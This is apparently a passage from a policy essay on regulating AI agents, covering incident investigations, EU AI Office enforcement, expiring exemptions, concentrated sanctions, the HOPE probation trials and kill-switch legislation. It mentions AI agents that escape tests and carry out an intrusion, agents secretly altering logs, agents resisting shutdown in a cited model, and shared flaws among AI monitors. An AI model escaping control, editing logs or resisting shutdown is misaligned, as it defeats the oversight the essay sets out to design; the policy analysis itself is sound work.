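Reports show that an incident happened, but a regulator also needs to know whether it could happen again. After the July intrusion, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the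 developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

A full investigation could take weeks or months, which is fast enough to correct gradual erosion but far too slow to stop a sudden break. METR therefore also suggests narrower initial investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

Amodei would go further and place evaluators permanently inside AI companies, with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. At OpenAI, an embedded evaluator might have connected the warning signs that different teams saw in May, June and July. But people who work in a company for years may come to accept its anomalies, as the engineers at NASA did. Rotating evaluators regularly would reduce that risk, and they should report to someone outside the company who can act on what they find.

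### European powers and the people to use them

The EU has given officials more legal power over general-purpose AI models than the United States has. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, order corrections and evaluate models. It can carry out evaluations before release, restrict access to models and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, 3% would be $300 million. Even if the chance of that fine were 1%, the expected fine would be $3 million, as much as California could collect for three proven violations of SB 53.

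The office has first used the mildest of these powers, formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August and reports that providers of the riskiest models received additional questions. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) dates the requests to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. The requests cover safety, security and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

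The July intrusion is a harder case for regulators. By 31 July, Commission officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By October, the EU was investigating both companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. If it doesn't, the office's large fines would not apply to the kind of incident most likely to warn of a sudden break.

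Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, in Yicai). The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Those channels could reveal near misses that a company prefers not to report.

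Capacity may limit the EU more than its legal powers do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff, about one for each company that received a request. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, but by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact.

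A legislature could tie an agency's budget to the amount of activity it oversees. In the overload example, enforcers who can handle two cases a week for every 100 agents keep the sanction probability at 40%. If each case costs $500, a weekly levy of $10 per agent would pay for them, and the budget would grow without a new vote each year. But companies would have a reason to undercount their agents. Inspectors also take time to train, so the agency would need to hire them before the number of agents grew.

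### Exemptions that expire

An exemption with an end date lapses unless somebody argues for continuing it, so nobody has to make the case for ending it. Setting end dates takes little effort and suits gradual erosion well, because officials can correct many small concessions without proving that any one of them caused harm.

End dates are less useful if the industry depends on the exemption by the time it expires. Suppose a state lets an AI service renew prescriptions for two years, and after 18 months the service handles most renewals. The state will probably extend the exemption regardless of how the service has performed. It could prevent this by setting the exemption to end after two years or once the service handles 20% of renewals, whichever comes first.

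Legislators can also change when rules take effect. The EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. A delay can be sensible if the technical standards are unfinished, but repeated delays would make a temporary exemption permanent. Officials could make repeated delays harder by publishing evidence about the exempted systems before each extension.

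### Restoring compliance one group at a time

If compliance has already collapsed, an agency may lack the resources to enforce the rules against everyone. Kleiman proposes concentrating sanctions on one group until it complies, then extending them to the next.

In the overload example, all 5,000 agents are violating, and the agency can handle 100 cases a week. If it spreads those cases across all the agents, each faces a 2% chance of sanction. If it announces that it will use all 100 cases on one group of 250 agents, the chance in that group rises to 40%, which is enough to make everyone comply except the 5% who always violate, or about 13 agents. Sanctioning them takes about 13 cases a week and leaves about 87 for the next group.

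| Round | Cases spent on earlier groups | Cases left for a new group | Agents in the new group | Total agents covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 13 | 87 | 219 | 469 |
| 3 | 23 | 77 | 191 | 660 |
| 4 | 33 | 67 | 167 | 828 |

Each round covers fewer new agents, because the agency has to keep punishing the remaining violators in the earlier groups. The total can approach 2,000 but not exceed it, since 5% of 2,000 is 100 cases. The agency could cover more agents by sanctioning only 40% of violators in the groups it had already covered, which is just enough to keep the others compliant. The limit would then be 5,000 agents, the original tipping point, where the agency would have no spare capacity and a few extra violations could start another collapse. Concentrating enforcement can therefore recover lost compliance without a larger budget, but it cannot support more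 than 5,000 agents.

If the agency started with one delivery company, its rivals could keep violating the rules and undercut it. Starting with every delivery company in one region would treat direct competitors alike. A company in the first group might still object that the agency had singled it out, so the agency should publish its reasons and the order of the later groups beforehand.

### What the HOPE trials imply

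The best-known practical test of these ideas is a probation programme, later called HOPE, that Judge Steven Alm started in Honolulu in 2004 with a few dozen offenders. He warned them that every failed drug test or missed appointment would quickly lead to a short jail stay. Angela Hawken and Kleiman then evaluated it in a randomised trial with 493 probationers. Over a year, police arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group also failed far fewer drug tests.

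A larger trial, with about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, did not repeat this success. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016 that HOPE did not clearly reduce rearrests overall. Local staff had followed the model fairly closely, so poor implementation does not easily explain the result. Ordinary probation may have been unusually lax in Honolulu, which would have made HOPE look better by comparison.

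Both trials compared individuals under two kinds of supervision. Neither tested whether concentrating sanctions can move a whole group from violation to compliance, so the disappointing replication does not refute Kleiman's arithmetic. But the arithmetic assumes that people respond strongly to a higher chance of punishment, and the replication makes that assumption less certain.

In some ways, companies that deploy AI agents should be easier to deter than probationers. Many probationers were addicted to drugs, while a company can calculate expected costs and change its agent's settings in an afternoon. A regulator could also copy the short, quick penalty by suspending an agent's access to a payment system for three days, if the company's licence allowed this. The drug test is harder to copy. It is cheap and usually gives a clear answer, but no equivalent can show whether an agent has secretly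 altered a log. Concentrated sanctions are therefore most promising for violations that inspectors can verify easily, such as missing records or a shutdown mechanism that does not work.

### Measures that help on both paths

Some precautions are worthwhile whichever account is right. Logs that agents cannot edit let investigators reconstruct violations years later, and in Graber's model they remove the main motive for a mass attack. Regular shutdown drills can reveal that a switch has stopped working or that staff have forgotten how to use it. Hospital clerks who stay in practice at processing payments can notice a slow decline in the payment agent and take over if it suddenly fails.

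Other measures reduce one risk while increasing the other. AI monitors expand an agency's capacity and can prevent overload, but if they all run on one model, a single flaw could make them all fail at once. The agency could use monitors from several developers and have people check a sample of their decisions. This would catch fewer violations per dollar, but if one monitor failed, others would still work.

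A central power to shut down AI systems could end a sudden break in minutes, but anyone who stole the credentials could switch off hospitals' agents, or the monitors that watch other agents. Officials might also neglect routine inspection because they expected to be able to stop anything serious. And if they often shut down agents that had obeyed the rules, agents would have less to lose by resisting, as in Saklakov's model. The Kill Switch Act would instead leave the switches with individual companies and give the government the power to order their use. This avoids a single set of credentials but depends on each company to carry out the order.

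### Rules made too early

Regulators who act before they understand a technology may write rules that are hard to remove, but waiting for better evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. The Carnegie study calls this an evidence dilemma. Rules can also become outdated quickly. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power at current market prices. If those prices halved, a system that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million and fall outside the law, although it would be just as capable.

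The bill would deal with this by having the department update its definitions every year. Legislators could also start with duties to keep records and report incidents, which are fairly easy to change and produce the evidence for later rules. This approach works better for gradual erosion than for a sudden break. If the first clear evidence of a dangerous capability is an agent that nobody can stop, regulators who waited for evidence will have acted too late. The case for acting early is therefore strongest when the harm would be permanent and the rule could later be reversed.

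Federal law could also prevent states from correcting a mistake. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since published an outline that would let states keep more protective laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard. Different state laws make compliance more expensive, but they let legislators compare results. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

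### Emergency powers that officials could abuse

A government that can switch off an AI system could use that power to punish a company it dislikes or shut down a service its critics rely on. The Kill Switch Act has some protections against this. The department would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, and report to Congress afterward. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

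These protections are weaker than they look. The order would stay in force during reconsideration, and if the department did not answer within five days, the company's request would fail. The bill sets no expiry date for orders. It also defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that the term could cover any system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A chatbot that gave customers unauthorised discounts might qualify, so an official who wanted an excuse to issue an order could probably find one. Legislators could narrow the definition to dangerous conduct and make each order expire after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it.

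Governments may use emergency powers even if legislators refuse to write them into law. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June, before Lieu and Moran had introduced their bill. Amodei argues that decisions to block a model should follow a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive judgements. A statute could limit emergency powers to narrowly defined conditions and a short period, with quick access to a court. This could restrain officials who would otherwise improvise, while still letting them act within the hours that a sudden break might leave.
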